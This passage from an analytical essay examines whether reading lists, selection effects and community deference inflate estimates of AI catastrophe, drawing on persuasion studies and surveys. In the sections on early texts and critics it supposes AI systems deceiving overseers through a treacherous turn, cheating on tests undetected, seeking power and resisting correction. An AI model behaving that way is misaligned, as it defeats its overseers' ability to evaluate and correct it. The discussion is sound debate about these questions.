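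Students who had read both sides predicted an average of 11.3 votes for the plaintiff. Those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, shifts of 5 and 9 percentage points in the expected vote. The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident, giving ranges about 10.4 votes wide compared with 11.1 for students who had read both sides, but their predictions were no more accurate on average.

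The bias was largest when both sides had strong and evenly matched arguments. Leaving the sceptics off a reading list therefore does most harm if they have a good case, and should change readers' conclusions much less if their objections are as weak as some course organisers think. Brenner and colleagues also found that asking people to judge how strong the other side's case was, compared with the one they had read, greatly reduced the bias. A course could do this with a single discussion prompt.

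People differ a lot in how well they account for missing evidence. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) ran experiments in which participants saw only a selected part of the evidence. Some corrected fully for the selection, but many answered exactly as someone would who ignored the evidence they couldn't see. The same syllabus might therefore badly mislead one participant but not another, and a course's average result would not show this difference.

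Adding objections to a one-sided reading list could raise estimates further if the list also refutes them. *Testing a model of message sidedness* compares three ways of making a case, using 17 messages. Raising objections and refuting them was the most persuasive, followed by giving only one side, then by mentioning objections without answering them. A review by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe found much the same for topics other than advertising. It drew on 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*.

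If this ranking holds for AI risk, a course that rebuts every objection it presents could raise estimates more than a course that omits objections, and it would also look fairer.

The AI Impacts polls fit this pattern. The first round listed a few counterarguments under each argument, without replies. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. The organisers then dropped the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%.

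However, these answers were very noisy. As a control, some participants read that AI might contribute a lot to music production, presented as a reason to fear for humanity. Two of the ten real arguments raised estimates less than this control did.

There is also reason to doubt that presentation matters much. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders face, including whether to mention the other side, and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. But in studies like these, a single persuader argues for the same conclusion in different ways. Assigning an essay by someone who disagrees is a bigger change, because it adds arguments the first author may never have thought of.

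In 2016, Alexander assigned more than 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, one of five essays according to the last digit of their date of birth (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, 2016). Four essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, the control, was about whether we live in a simulation. Average concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. After a month, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four groups that read the AI essays were still significantly more concerned than the control group.

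One of the four essays was Alexander's own list of questions and answers, which addressed common objections. The research on refutation suggests that this essay would do best, but it had no significant advantage over the others.

Half a point is a modest change, and some of it may have been politeness towards a writer the participants liked. Nearly all of them had also heard of the debate before. Those who knew only a little about it moved by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the change among everyone else. Alexander didn't add an opposing essay, so we can't tell how much of the rise would have remained if he had. We also can't tell from his results whether the tenth essay on a course has as much effect as the first.

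### Counting one premise several times

The tenth essay on a reading list should often raise a reader's estimate much less than the first. Suppose a reader starts at 5% and reads five texts, each of which seems strong enough to triple the odds of catastrophe. If the texts are independent, the odds rise from 1:19 to 243:19, or about 93%. But if all five rest on the same premise, such as that a sufficiently capable AI will pursue a fixed goal single-mindedly, and the later texts add no new support for it, only the first should count. The odds then rise to 3:19, or about 14%.

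Real texts probably overlap partly. If half of what each of the four later texts says is new, together they count as two independent texts, and the odds rise to 27 to 19, or 59%. The same five texts can therefore justify anything from 14% to 93%, depending on how much they overlap, and a reader who judges each text separately can't tell which figure is right.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann asked participants to estimate a number from several reports, some of which partly repeated the same underlying information. They scored each person on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the repetition and 1 means treating the reports as independent. The median score was 0.68. It was still 0.65 when participants earned about twice as much, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation. When the task was simpler, the median fell to zero.

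A reader with a score of 0.68 would move about two-thirds of the way from 14% to 93%, to around 67%. This is only an illustration, because combining numerical reports is much simpler than weighing essays. But overlap is also harder to see between essays than between numbers, and people handled it well only when it was easy to work out.

Texts on a syllabus can overlap because they share an author (Ngo wrote three of the 14 core readings on his own syllabus) or because their authors learned the subject from one another. Different titles and examples can then make one idea look like several.

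Some arguments for worry are separate. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the arguments AI Impacts used in its polls. Three of them (competent agents with the wrong goals, AI as a second species, and humans becoming inferior) depend on AI systems that act for themselves and outcompete people. The argument about competition is that rivals can be driven to outcomes none of them wants, and that AI will make such contests more intense. It could hold even if every AI did what its owner asked. A reader who stops believing that AI systems will act for themselves and outcompete people should become less worried about all three arguments but can keep most of their worry about competition.

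Sceptics can make the same mistake, because several articles that expect AI to spread slowly through the economy may all rely on the same history of electricity and computers. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, the blogger segyges tries to avoid this by listing only objections that overlap little, if at all, and says that refuting any one of them would considerably strengthen the case for doom. Organisers could test the other side similarly by asking which of their core readings would still be convincing if one premise were false.

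### When the unconvinced leave

Selection can raise a group's average estimate even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 newcomers each start with one of three estimates, and the more worried they are, the more likely they are to stay.

| Estimate of catastrophe | Newcomers | Share who stay | Number who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| 10% | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| 40% | 200 | 60% | 120 |
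| Average estimate | 12% | | 27% |

The average estimate rises from 12% to about 27% because the most worried fifth of the newcomers make up almost three-fifths of those who remain. The 795 people who left average about 8%, but a survey of the community wouldn't reach them. The same process could explain Field's finding that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, since people who find a subject unconvincing have little reason to study it.

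Selection can later change newcomers' estimates, because the people who stay run the next course and lead its discussions. If the next 1,000 newcomers have the same estimates as the first and move a quarter of the way towards the 27% they hear from those people, their average will rise from 12% to about 16%. Some of this deference could be sensible, because people who stay learn more about AI, but in this example nothing they learned had changed their estimates.

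Selection also affects who hears the later arguments. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes an essay of the same name by the economist Philip Trammell. He imagines people hearing the case for an unusual claim in rounds, each judging the strength of the arguments with some random error. Those who find the first round too weak leave, and the rest raise their objections and hear a second round in reply. After a few rounds, most of the people who have studied the arguments in depth believe the claim. Their agreement is little evidence that it is true, because only people persuaded by the earlier arguments heard the later ones. Trammell thinks most randomly chosen people would not be convinced if they had to hear every round.

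The effect is stronger when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument with five steps, and each step convinces 80% of those who reach it. At the end 328 people remain, all of whom accept the conclusion, and the other 672 have dropped out along the way. About two-thirds of the group rejected the argument, yet each sceptic's objection looks like a mistake to most people who considered it, because four in five of them accepted the step she rejected.

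A blogger known as 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 also quotes, adds that weak opening claims can protect later ones by putting off most of the critical readers who would have found faults in them. 1a3orn compares this with an advance-fee scam, in which an implausible first email screens out people who would see through the scheme later. A movement can lose its critics this way without anyone intending it. If the newcomer to the EA fellowship leaves because their doubts went unanswered in the first session, later sessions lose a useful critic.

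### Who spends years on the question

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2023. He was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that AGI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into looking for counterarguments. He compared the result to Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence, which he said had reassured doubting priests because the subject is complex and hard to grasp.

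A member of Sempere's forecasting group explained why the imbalance would persist. People who put the risk below one in a million when they first hear of it will rarely spend years as dissidents in the field. Their objections therefore stay undeveloped, and the other side has good answers to them. The same people might build a far more competitive case if they had to work on it full-time. The forecaster didn't think this showed that the worriers were wrong, since defenders of evolution also have a ready answer to every creationist objection. But it does make winning most of the arguments weaker evidence than it feels. Sempere still put the risk at around 10%.

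Raemon, a LessWrong user who commented on Noosphere89's post, describes being persuaded in a way that fits both sides of this dispute. Raemon was hesitant at first because the arguments were complicated and a clever person might make them convincing even if they were false. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly because critics such as Hanson didn't seem to understand or address the main points. More recently, Raemon has found some critics who address most of those points. Their objections affected Raemon's view of what to do about AI, but not the belief that it is extremely risky.

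Raemon looked for the other side's arguments and became more worried because they seemed weak. Opponents would give weak replies if the case for worry were sound, because there would be no flaw to find. But Trammell's process would also produce weak replies, because the people best placed to find a flaw may have left early. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence, but argued that the selection effect limits how much anyone can learn from them.

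Other people became worried without such long study of the arguments. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, written in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini says he wasn't worried five years earlier but now sees reason for some concern in the current state of the world. An estimate that rises as AI becomes more capable is harder to attribute to a reading list, though people who change their minds this way also become more likely to join the group that gets surveyed.

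### Are there arguments left to find?

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, replied to Sempere that selection was a real but minor factor. He wrote that people had argued about AI risk for decades, with a lot of effort on both sides. Even if ten times as much work went into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the imbalance would matter far less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. A reader who suspected a list was one-sided could find the main objections with a few more minutes of searching.

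Bensinger also thought the strongest pressures favored lower estimates. Machine learning researchers far outnumber people who work on AI risk, and they have financial and social reasons to say that their field is safe. MIRI began with the aim of building AGI as quickly as possible, and Yudkowsky became worried only after examining his own assumption that it would go well. Peter Thiel, one of MIRI's first large donors, stopped giving within a few years because, in Bensinger's account, Thiel found the institute too gloomy.

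Sempere answered that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue that he was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a list he had published of reasons to be less worried. He also warned Sempere against a test that nobody with a high estimate could pass, in which people who mostly give arguments for doom must be hiding the counterarguments, and people who give both equally can't really think doom is likely. Sempere said he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding arguments, and a community can have a lopsided stock of them even if all its members are honest.

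Bensinger's point about diminishing returns is right, but it depends on how much work the smaller side has done. Suppose each year of full-time work uncovers a tenth of the good arguments a side has yet to find. If believers have put in 500 years and sceptics 50, both will have found more than 99% of theirs, and the ten-to-one imbalance hardly matters. If the totals are 100 and 10, believers will have found nearly all of theirs and sceptics only 65%. We can't tell from the age of the debate which case is closer to the truth. Bensinger thought the work on the sceptical side had been shallower, the sort of thing people come up with to win a conversation or write an opinion piece. If so, the second case describes 2023 better.

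Later criticism partly supports him. If sceptics had already found nearly all their arguments, later critics should mostly have repeated old ones. Some of the recent case for slow progress does resemble what Hanson said in 2008. But "AI as Normal Technology", *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and the academic papers on instrumental convergence are much more developed than the three short pieces Nielsen could recommend, so the sceptics evidently had more work to do.

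On the other hand, eight weeks of debate with sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study lowered the concerned group's estimates only a little. The sceptics would probably have found a decisive objection if one had been easy to find. But eight weeks is much less than the years Sempere's colleague had in mind, so objections that are harder to find could remain.

AI has also changed a great deal since 2023, so both sides have more to learn and argue about, even if they have run out of things to say about older systems. Sempere already doubted that the early concepts fitted deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

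Even if Bensinger is right about the debate as a whole, his reply helps only readers who look beyond the reading list. A newcomer who knows that Hanson's posts exist can find them in a few minutes, but many of Enke's participants answered as though evidence they hadn't seen did not exist.

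## Do people who read this material give higher estimates than people who do not?

LessWrong's members have surveyed one another since 2009, usually asking how much of the Sequences each person had read. AI did not come first among possible disasters in any of the five surveys from 2011 to 2016, although it should have if the Sequences simply passed Yudkowsky's fears on to their readers.

### What LessWrong readers feared most

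In 2011, 194 of the 1,090 respondents (17.8%) named an engineered pandemic as the disaster they feared most, and 180 (16.5%) named "unfriendly AI", according to *2011 Survey Results*. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* gives the full question for that year, which asked what was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Respondents also estimated the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without any such disaster. The last column of the table is 100% minus their median answer.

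| Survey | Named an engineered pandemic | Named AI | AI's rank | Median chance of any such disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17.8% | 16.5% | Second | 20% |
| 2012 | 23.0% | 13.5% | Third | 20% |
| 2013 | 22.8% | 14.2% | Third | 20% |
| 2014 | 20.6% | 16.2% | Second | 20% |
| 2016 | 22.5% | 17.2% | Third | 20% |

The surveys had no separate question about the probability of an AI disaster, but many respondents' answers imply an upper limit on their estimate of it. Suppose someone gave 20% to all such disasters together and thought a pandemic more likely than AI. Only one disaster can come first, so that person must have given AI less than 10%. Some respondents were far more pessimistic (in 2011 a quarter of them put the chance of disaster at 50% or more), but a typical LessWrong reader of those years can't have put the risk from AI much above 10%.

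Most heavy readers in 2011 did not name AI, although casual visitors might have diluted the overall results. That year, 420 people said they had read about three-quarters of the Sequences or more. Even if all 180 people who named AI were among them, the other 240 (57%) named something else or gave no answer.

The ranking does depend on how bad the disaster has to be. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) polled participants at a conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100, and a 5% chance that a superintelligent AI would. For human extinction, the pandemic fell to 2% while AI stayed at 5%. Participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, while a pandemic would leave survivors. LessWrong's threshold of 90% falls between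 a billion deaths and extinction, so a reader could name pandemics and still think AI more likely to cause extinction.

### Readers who had read more

Committed LessWrong members were more worried about AI than casual ones in the 2011 survey. One user combined three measures into a single score: how much of the Sequences people had read, how long they had been in the community, and their "karma", the points other users had given them. Among 822 respondents, those with higher scores thought a catastrophe by 2100 more likely and were more likely to name AI as the main danger. Both results were statistically significant and held when the user left out time in the community. But the user published only the direction of each difference, so we don't know how large the differences were.

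This is the best evidence for the critics in any of the LessWrong surveys, though people who find the essays convincing are also the ones who keep reading them. In the same analysis, committed members gave cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them, a lower chance of working than casual members did, though they were more likely to have signed up for it or to be considering it. Yudkowsky has long recommended cryonics, so the lower estimates don't fit the idea that readers absorb whatever he believes.

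Later surveys found weaker links. In 2013 the organisers compared all the numerical answers with one another and found that time in the community predicted nothing of interest, but their comparison didn't cover how much of the Sequences people had read. In 2014, people who thought well of MIRI's mission gave humanity a slightly lower chance of reaching 2100 safely. The correlation was only 0.17, so these opinions accounted for about 3% of the variation in the answers.

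By 2023, respondents' median estimate of the chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster had dropped from 80% to 65%. Some of this drop may be an error, because the question's label suggested the opposite of its text, and a few people may have given the chance of disaster instead. The sample had also shrunk from about 3,000 people in 2016 to 558, and committed members were probably more likely to find the survey. About 38% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, up from 23% in 2011.

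If the increase was real, the Sequences are unlikely to have caused it, since they hadn't changed. AI had changed, and the median respondent's expected date for the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, went from 2080 in 2016 to 2040 in 2023. LessWrong had also changed, and the 2023 survey asked members whether it was good that the site had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content". Newer posts could therefore have made people more worried even if the old essays did not.

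### Machine learning researchers

Most machine learning researchers have had little contact with the introductory texts, which makes them a useful comparison group. AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading conferences several times. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *2022 AI expert survey results* reports the same median, although 48% of respondents gave at least 10% and a quarter gave zero.

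The median estimate was 5% again in 2023, when 2,778 authors took part. Researchers' forecast for machines that could outperform people at every task had moved from 45 years away in 2016 to 37 years away in 2022, so expecting AI sooner did not, by itself, make the median researcher more worried. Researchers who have since worked with much more capable systems might answer differently. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites, in which over half gave at least 10%, points to a small increase at most.

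The 2022 survey also shows how rough these numbers are, since the wording of a question can evidently double the answer even among experts. AI Impacts added two questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment and put them to different groups of researchers. The median answer was 5% for any such outcome caused by AI. It was 10% for outcomes caused specifically by people losing control of AI, although these can't be more likely than the broader category.

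Critics have mostly objected that the people who answer these surveys may not be representative. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed out that only 15% of those invited had responded, and that unworried researchers might not have opened the survey. One researcher who ignored her invitation told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract people who get less email or are keen to have their voices heard. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis".

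AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a related objection, that sceptics might give up halfway through the survey. About 95% of those who started it finished, and the medians would stay at 5% even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least concerned. This is convincing about people who started the survey, but not about people who never opened it. Field summarises the results as roughly 40% of respondents giving more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. If that is right, those respondents make up only 6% of everyone invited, and the 85% who did not respond could hold almost any view.

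If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true median for researchers overall is below 5%, and the gap between them and people in AI safety is larger than it appears.

### The public and AI safety leaders

People who have never heard the arguments still put the risk well above zero. In the AI Impacts polls of ordinary Americans, the median estimate before reading any argument was 11%, about twice the researchers' figure. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed. Few of them can have read *Superintelligence*, but by then they had seen months of headlines about ChatGPT and decades of films about murderous machines.

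Leaders in AI safety gave much higher estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers about 60 people who attended a meeting on the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. A reader suggested that documents circulated for the meeting might have swayed the answers. The organiser agreed this was possible but thought many people had filled in the survey before reading the documents.

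| Group | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| Americans in the AI Impacts polls | Extinction or substantial disempowerment | 11% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

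Differences in wording explain only part of the gap between the leaders and the researchers. Disempowerment is broader than extinction, and some of the leaders pointed out that it might not be a catastrophe if human values survived. But the leaders' question had a deadline and the researchers' didn't, which should have lowered the leaders' answers.

People who work on AI safety, most of whom have presumably read some of this material, give higher estimates than people who haven't. But estimates don't rise steadily with exposure, because the public knows the least about AI and gives higher estimates than the researchers who build it. The estimates from Oxford in 2008 also don't fit the critics' view well. The participants were attending a conference on catastrophic risks at the university where Bostrom worked, yet their median estimate was the same as that of researchers who mostly didn't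 know his arguments. However, the conference covered many kinds of disaster, so many of the participants may not have specialised in AI.

### Why familiarity and worry go together

Field measured respondents' knowledge of AI safety and their concern about it. He invited 1,090 people and got 111 responses, most of them from academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but someone who puts the risk at 1% could easily agree with that. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least one in five respondents agreed with both statements.

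People who knew more safety concepts were more concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and leaves about 95% of the variation in answers unexplained.

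Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. A critic of the introductory texts could use the same correlation to argue that the research literature makes people gloomy. These explanations differ mainly on whether the literature is credible. If advanced AI really would tend to seek power, people who learn why should become more worried, much as medical students worry more about antibiotic resistance when they learn how bacteria develop it.

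Concern could also lead researchers to become familiar with these ideas. A researcher might be alarmed by what a new model can do, look for other people who are worried, and pick up their vocabulary. Field would record this researcher as both familiar and concerned, the same as one who had been persuaded by an essay.

A few respondents may account for much of the pattern. About one in eleven were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through the Cambridge fellowship where he ran the survey. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics. Naturally, they also knew the safety concepts. A few such people in a sample of 111 produce a correlation even if knowledge makes no difference to anyone else's views.

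Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning itself. It would be equally hasty to conclude that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work or that sceptics are unconcerned because they haven't read enough about safety.

Some respondents believed something close to one of the central ideas without having studied it. About half (51%) expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, but 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence by name, so at least one in seven must be in both groups. They may have worked the idea out for themselves or picked it up from films.

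### Measuring people before and after

A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Studies that present people with the arguments and then measure any change come closer to doing so. The studies described earlier found mostly small effects, whether people read one short passage or spent eight weeks debating the other side.

Field's experiment also had too few respondents to reveal a small effect. Only 87 of the 111 got past the reading, or about 22 for each of the four passages. The answers moved slightly towards concern. Some readers were more annoyed than persuaded. One complained that the passage extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

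In 2022, before its eight-week project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried persuasion on a larger scale in a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts alone, then spent several months in teams trying to persuade one another, with rewards for good explanations. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and the gap between the two groups had hardly narrowed. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its participants, like the 22 people in the later project, were mostly experienced adults with settled views, and students meeting the subject for the first time might be easier to persuade.

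Vael Gates, who studied how AI experts respond to arguments about risk, came closer to testing the texts that courses use. In 2022, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to read and rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred pieces by others in their field, and technical pieces to philosophical ones. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, part of which Ngo had made core reading. They much preferred these posts to Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI might seek power. Gates and Burns tested which texts the researchers found agreeable and informative, but didn't measure whether anyone's estimate of catastrophe changed.

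Gates had also interviewed about 100 AI researchers earlier that year and presented the standard arguments to them. When Gates's team contacted them again some months later, about half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a larger effect than the experiments suggest. But people who have spent an hour talking with someone may exaggerate how much it affected them, and a lasting effect needn't mean a higher estimate.

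The gap between machine learning researchers, at 5%, and AI safety leaders, at 25%, is a more than sixfold difference in the odds of catastrophe (1:19 versus 1:3). The largest measured rise in probability estimates was an average of six percentage points, at the Harvard talk. For someone who started at 50%, that raises the odds by about 27%, and it would take eight such increases, compounded, to raise them sixfold. This is possible, since a course contains far more than eight texts, but the later texts would have to be as persuasive as the first, and readers would have to stay persuaded. The effect of the essays Alexander assigned had partly worn off after a month. The gap is easier to explain if many of the people who became leaders in AI safety were unusually worried to begin with.

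Course organisers could settle much of this by collecting estimates from applicants. AI Safety Collab's published figures cover satisfaction and completion, not whether participants became more worried. An organiser could ask every applicant for an estimate before the first reading and again at the end, including those who dropped out. When a course had more good applicants than places, the organiser could choose at random who started now and who waited for the next round. Comparing the two groups a few months later would show how much the course had changed people's estimates, without having to guess who was already worried. A third group that took the course and also read the strongest opposing essays would test the critics' main claim directly.

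### Same texts, different numbers

People who have read much the same material still disagree enormously. Many of the AI safety leaders must have encountered the orthogonality thesis and the treacherous turn early in their careers, yet the group's estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. A quarter of them gave about 14% or less, a quarter gave 50% or more, and nine gave at least 70%.

Prominent researchers in AI safety and governance also disagreed considerably about which catastrophe scenarios were most likely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, conducted in August 2020, received responses from 75 of the 135 researchers invited, who came from organisations such as MIRI and Bostrom's institute. If they had simply adopted the early texts' picture of the future, most would probably have chosen the scenario in which a single superintelligence seizes control.

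Averages can also make insiders look more certain than they are. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports that 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk responded. It advises against drawing strong conclusions from the totals because respondents attached so many caveats to their numbers.

None of this rules out a shared bias. If early reading tripled everyone's odds, someone who would have said 2% would say about 6%, and someone who would have said 50% would say 75%. The group would look as divided as before, but everyone in it would be too pessimistic. The range of estimates counts against the claim that the texts determine what people believe, but not against the milder claim that they push everyone's estimates upwards.

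### Worried scientists from outside

Geoffrey Hinton's case suggests that people can reach high estimates without the introductory texts. He was in his seventies when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought AI would take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people, but no longer did. His reasons were largely technical. Many copies of a digital system can learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, which human brains can't do, and he came to think this might make digital intelligence better than the biological kind.

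Hinton's reasons resemble the older arguments in places. He has warned that an AI given a goal would realize that gaining more control is useful, which is the idea of instrumental convergence. He may have worked this out alone, or he may have heard it from colleagues, since the idea had been circulating for 15 years by 2023. His case therefore doesn't show what someone who had never come across the idea would believe. But it would be hard to argue that a reading list gave him a pessimistic prior early in his career, since he spent most of that career building the technology.

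Hinton seems to have lowered his public estimate in deference to other people's opinions. In 2024 he explained that his own estimate was more than 50%, but that he usually gave 10–20% to allow for the views of people he knew who thought the risk was smaller. Deference can also raise a newcomer's estimate if most of the people around them are worried.

In May 2023, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and had helped develop the same technology over the same decades, continued to dismiss the danger.

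## Did the early texts assume a kind of AI that was never built?

Hinton grew worried as he watched neural networks improve, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom made their case years before anyone had built a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some critics think they had a different kind of AI in mind. If so, part of the pessimism applied only to that kind of AI, and newcomers kept adopting it after AI had turned out differently.

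### AIXI and Eurisko

Sempere wrote in 2023 that many of the arguments he had absorbed seemed to come from imagining either AIXI or a much more powerful Eurisko.

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-maker. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighting. No computer could carry out the calculation, but AIXI gives theorists a precise description of an agent that only maximises one fixed quantity.

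Douglas Lenat wrote a program called Eurisko around 1980. It applied explicit rules of thumb, some of which were for improving the others. A far more powerful Eurisko would be an AI that could read, understand and keep improving its own code.

Language models are built differently. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers. A procedure called gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, people or programs score the model's answers, and further small changes make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers don't write a goal into the system, and no one can reliably identify one by examining the numbers.

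Yudkowsky expected little from neural networks. In an early essay, he wrote that he was instinctively suspicious of people who wanted to solve a problem with one, because he thought anyone who really understood the problem wouldn't need it.

Sempere listed fears that suited a powerful Eurisko but might not apply by default to near-term AI. They included alien values, a desire to dominate the world, the cunning needed for a treacherous turn, and self-improvement. He thought the early picture of AI helped people think of things that could go wrong but didn't show that they would. He wasn't sure which fears carried over to deep learning, so he lowered his estimate.

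If the fears came from the kind of AI the early texts imagined, the case for catastrophe is now much weaker. The arguments that an AI would seize resources, resist correction and push a small mistake in its goal to an extreme all depend on its being a maximiser. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 40% largely because of these arguments should have reconsidered when developers started building a different kind of AI. If the estimate stayed at 40%, it was probably based on something other than the arguments.

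The early texts weren't quite as narrow as this suggests. Yudkowsky's tank story is about a neural network that learned the wrong thing from its examples, and his molecular smiley faces come from a machine that learned what happiness looks like. Bostrom discussed AIs that would learn human values instead of having a programmer write them down. Yudkowsky also expected in 2008 that people with only shallow insight into intelligence would build it, which describes deep learning rather well. The objection is much stronger against how the early texts pictured the finished agent than against how they thought people would make one.

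### Critics who start from real systems

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether anyone would build a maximiser. A true maximiser would have to work out the best of all possible actions, which no physical system can do. Grace calls real agents pseudo-agents and places them on a spectrum, with a thermostat near one end and, further along, a system that takes every opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees, including building a mining empire to pay for it.

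Grace thinks many useful systems could stay closer to a thermostat than to a maximiser. An AI might tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, without looking for new ways to make it tidier. Companies want AI that works unsupervised, but if maximisers are as hard to control as the theory holds, companies also have a selfish reason to stop short of building one. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

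Earlier writers answer this by arguing that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, and so become more like a maximiser. Grace replies with an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the inconsistency and decides to value oranges and pears equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so it is no more consistent than before. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successes, but argues that the pressure towards consistency has some finite strength and that nobody has measured whether it is strong enough to matter.

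Companies have since worked hard on AI agents that carry out long tasks, so Grace's most reassuring scenario, in which customers mostly want systems that turn one input into one output, has not lasted. Her argument that purposefulness comes in degrees still stands, since an agent can be far more purposeful than a thermostat without wanting to control everything.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of doom at about 5%, objected point by point in 2023 to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had compared training an AI with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes and produced people who use contraception. Pope answered that our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it. He argued that language models do learn about human values from their training text, so developers can reward them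 for acting on those values directly.

Pope also disputed the relevance of Yudkowsky's map of possible minds. He expects AIs to fall in a small region of that map near humans, because developers train them on human writing with a learning process he thinks resembles the brain's. He added that existing safety methods usually carry over when researchers find better ways to build AI.

Pope's advice for avoiding an AI that wants power was essentially not to reward AIs for bad actions. This works only if developers can recognise bad actions, and a model that cheats on a test without getting caught looks the same to them as one that passed honestly.

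In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on how people use AI than on how it works internally. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They also separate what an AI can do from how much power people give it. They argue that a system will have to perform well on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones, and that an AI that took instructions too literally would fail long before it was in charge of anything important.

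This is a good answer to the paperclip maximiser but a weaker one to the treacherous turn, because a deceptive AI would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as a real problem that engineers can work on, and they prefer preparing society to withstand many kinds of AI failure to planning around one account of the future. Their case also depends on organisations being as careful with AI as they have been with other dangerous technologies.

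### One argument, from 2007 to now

The early argument that human values are hard to specify has changed, though its conclusion has stayed the same. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until it gets the outcome you asked for. You ask it to move her as far as possible from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You can keep adding conditions forever, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality".

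Soares used a similar example in a 2017 talk, from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said that as fictional depictions of AI go, this was "pretty realistic".

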